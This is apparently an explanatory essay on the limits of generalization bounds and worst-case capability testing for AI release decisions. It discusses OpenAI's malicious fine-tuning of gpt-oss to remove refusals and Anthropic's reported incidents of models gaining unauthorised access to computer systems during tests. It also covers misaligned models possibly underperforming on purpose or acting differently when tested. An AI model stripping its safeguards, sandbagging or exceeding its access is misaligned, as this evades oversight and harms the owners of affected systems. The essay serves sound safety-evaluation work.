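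A bound may also apply to a different model from the one people use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that earlier bounds for large language models cover compressed versions. One, from Lotfi and colleagues in 2024, holds for a version of Meta's Llama 2 with each weight rounded to 2 bits, but may not hold for the original. Compression could harm some models more than others, so a proven ranking of the compressed versions might not apply to the originals.

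Other researchers keep the model fixed and bound only what they change. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers prompts that a program has optimised on a few examples. Even here, the number of possible prompts can make a bound vacuous. The simplest version of the argument applies Hoeffding's inequality to every prompt at once. If there are K possible prompts and n examples, then with probability 1 − δ the gap is at most

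√((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 20 tokens, ln K is about 216. For 100 examples and 95 percent confidence, the limit on the gap is 1.05, which is vacuous.

A prior, which assigns each prompt a probability before anyone looks at the examples, can lower the limit. It replaces ln K with ln(1/P), where P is the probability of the chosen prompt. If the prompt is natural enough that a language model gives it a probability of e^(−40), the limit drops to 0.46. The paper uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which generalize this idea, with priors that carry more information about the task. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) seeks useful bounds for another kind of change, training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

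The limit given by the formula with ln K also rises with prompt length, whether or not longer prompts do any worse on new data. With 10,000 examples, the limit on the gap is 0.10 for prompts of 20 tokens and 0.21 for prompts of 80 tokens, because there are more possible prompts at the longer length.

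## What can a worst-case test of a large model support in a release decision?

A worst-case test of a large model can show that the model is too dangerous to release, but it can't show by itself that the model is safe. The test searches for harmful abilities, so its result is a lower bound on the true worst case, and a decision to release needs an upper bound. To justify a release, developers must also judge who might misuse the model, what techniques those people will have, and what they could already do without it.

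A proof isn't feasible at this scale. OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has nearly 50,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the SDP-CROWN experiments. A verifier would also need a mathematical definition of harm, which is easy to write for a wrong label but not for a page of advice.

### Training a model towards misuse

OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights, retrain them and run the result privately. OpenAI can't withdraw the model once it is released. Developers of earlier open models had usually estimated the danger from how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. These OpenAI researchers therefore altered gpt-oss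 themselves before its release, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Starting from a near-final version of that model, they applied the company's most effective reinforcement learning methods, which reward successful answers. One round of training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. In other training, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology, giving it access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

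The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
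|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

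On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the rough expert baseline of 20 percent. Zero was a valid but very loose lower bound on what someone misusing the model could get from it. On both protocol tests, the retrained model scored below the expert level.

In cybersecurity, the extra training raised scores on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

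Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to misusers but would not substantially advance the frontier. Their finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, although they did not present it as a final judgement of the risk.

### Which way the test points

Wallace said the goal was to "estimate a rough 'upper bound' on the possible harms from adversaries", Infosecurity Magazine reported. That is a reasonable aim for a test that assumes such a well-equipped attacker, but the measured score is a lower bound.

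Let T be the score the testers reached, W the highest score any likely misuser could reach, and H the score at which the model becomes too dangerous to release. The testers really did reach T, so W is at least T. If T had been above H, W would have been too, and the test would have settled the matter. But T was below H, which leaves W on either side. The release is safe by this measure only if

W − T < H − T,

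meaning that the misuser's advantage over the testers is smaller than the safety margin.

The comparison with o3 doesn't change the direction of the bound. OpenAI's judgement that o3 is below High also relies on tests, so the argument that "gpt-oss scores below o3, and o3 is below High" rests on measured scores. Those scores don't show what either model could do if more skilled people worked with it. The two models were also about equal in outside tests, so the evidence that gpt-oss is below o3 is weaker than OpenAI's own tests suggest.

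A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed. Suppose we estimate before the test that there is a 30 percent chance a misuser could push the model past H. If the test would detect such a model 80 percent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.06/0.76, or about 8 percent. If it would detect one only 20 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 26 percent.

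### The premises that fill the gap

One premise is that the testers were at least as capable as any likely misuser. This is plausible for gpt-oss, because few attackers have OpenAI's training methods, and some of the biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. The testers also seemed to be running out of easy gains. Taking a majority vote among many answers did not improve the biology scores, and several additional techniques raised scores on the hacking puzzles by at most four percentage points.

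Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that a misuser might gain more by adding back dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional-level puzzles at least once if given 367 attempts at each, though this figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve and could be wrong. An attacker working offline could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

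A second team could check this premise by independently repeating the exercise with the same budget. Testers could also plot the score against the amount of computing used, to see whether it was still rising when they stopped. A stricter check would be to train a model to hide an ability of known strength and see whether the testers can recover it.

The case for release also assumes that no much better technique will appear. Because the weights stay in circulation, W has to cover every method invented while people still use the model. Nobody can check this in advance, but researchers can retest older open models each year to measure how many points new methods add. If they add five points a year, a margin of ten points lasts about two years. A developer can restrict access to a closed model when a retest finds a problem, but can't recall open weights, which is a good reason to require a wider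 margin before releasing them.

Later searches sometimes find what earlier ones missed. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity. These searches examined records rather than trying to draw out a model's abilities, but the first count was also a lower bound, because a search can miss cases.

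OpenAI's conclusion depends most on a different premise, that misusers can already get as much from other models. o3 doesn't support this premise, since OpenAI can monitor and restrict its use. The relevant comparison is with other open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those, so they underestimated what a misuser could get from them. They argue that this makes the comparison cautious, because most differences in the set-up favoured gpt-oss, so a model that still outperformed it is probably more capable.

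This argument is good for the tests where a rival did as well or better, but weaker where gpt-oss was ahead, because the lead could come from the model or from the extra training. Both scores are also lower bounds, so we can't use the separation rule for rankings to prove that gpt-oss adds nothing without an upper bound on what a misuser could get from it. Retraining the rivals in the same way would make the comparison much fairer, but it wouldn't supply that upper bound.

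Even a correct comparison can mislead if every developer relies on it. Suppose each new open model is allowed to score up to three points above the best one available. After ten releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher, although no single release raised the score much. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and recommend also considering absolute risk.

Finally, the scores have to track real harm. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps that someone misusing the model would find difficult, and a model could do badly on them and still help with something nobody tested. A controlled trial could check for this by having novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model.

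### What the outside reviewers asked for

METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, and METR counted eight. Some of the adopted changes strengthened the search. For example, METR asked for training data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added a set of laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. OpenAI also switched to a corrected version of ProtocolQA because an earlier one had overestimated performance.

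The main disagreement was about the threshold for calling a model High. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" covering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR counted this recommendation as only partly addressed.

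This is a serious gap because, without knowing the threshold, outsiders can't calculate the margin H − T or judge how large an advantage a misuser would need. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model's rating might therefore depend largely on that one test.

METR's review was also narrow in scope. Its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, OpenAI's threat model excluded the case where a biology start-up heavily retrains the model and publishes the result, which could let a novice benefit from the start-up's budget. The review needed OpenAI's approval before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, but METR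 did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI later applied the same worst-case result to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of gpt-oss models retrained to classify content, on the grounds that their training had included no additional biological or cybersecurity data. The inference is mostly sound. Anyone with gpt-oss could give it similar training, so the new models should add little to what a misuser could already do. But any abilities that the first test missed would carry over to the new models.

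### Low risk because of limited capability

Another way to get an upper bound is to assume the worst about a model's intentions and ask how much harm it could do. This resembles pessimal ablation, which assumes the worst about the unexplained parts of a small transformer, but here the unexplained part is the model's intentions. If even the worst intentions could cause only limited harm, evaluators don't need to know the model's real intentions.

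This argument became important in the debate about Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also argued that severe misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour without the company knowing, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

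METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but not with all of the reasons for it. Their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

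How long a low risk rating stays valid depends on why the risk was low. If good alignment training kept it low, a more capable model with the same training might be safe too. If the models couldn't do much damage, each gain in capability reduces the safety margin. Once that margin is gone, the remaining case for a low rating is the one Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

The argument also needs an upper bound on capability, and capability tests are also searches. The gpt-oss testers could train their model to do its best, but a misaligned model might deliberately do badly. METR's (2026) main objection to an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, was that a model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment tests. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibilities that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes and that abilities change suddenly with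 scale.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding when the model becomes able to cause a catastrophe, or earlier, when tests can no longer show that it is unable to. Suppose the hardest task in a test takes a skilled person one day. A model that fails most of the tasks is probably not ready for a month-long project. If a model solves them all, the test has saturated and gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, so the model might be able to handle two days of work or a year of it.

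Signs of this appeared during 2026, especially for the risk that AI takes over AI research and speeds it up dangerously. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for automated research. By August, according to the blog commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

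METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. The evidence is hard for anyone else to weigh, though. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

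A developer can make clear when an assessment expires by stating which future models it covers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic extended that conclusion to future models within a specified scope. Any model outside that scope needs a new argument, even if nothing has gone wrong.

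A conclusion with such a scope can become outdated quickly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of the development of a model known as Astra a year later, after it crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The weights of gpt-oss had not changed in that time, so any change in what a misuser could get from them depended on new techniques. Newer open models also reduced how much gpt-oss added to the risk.
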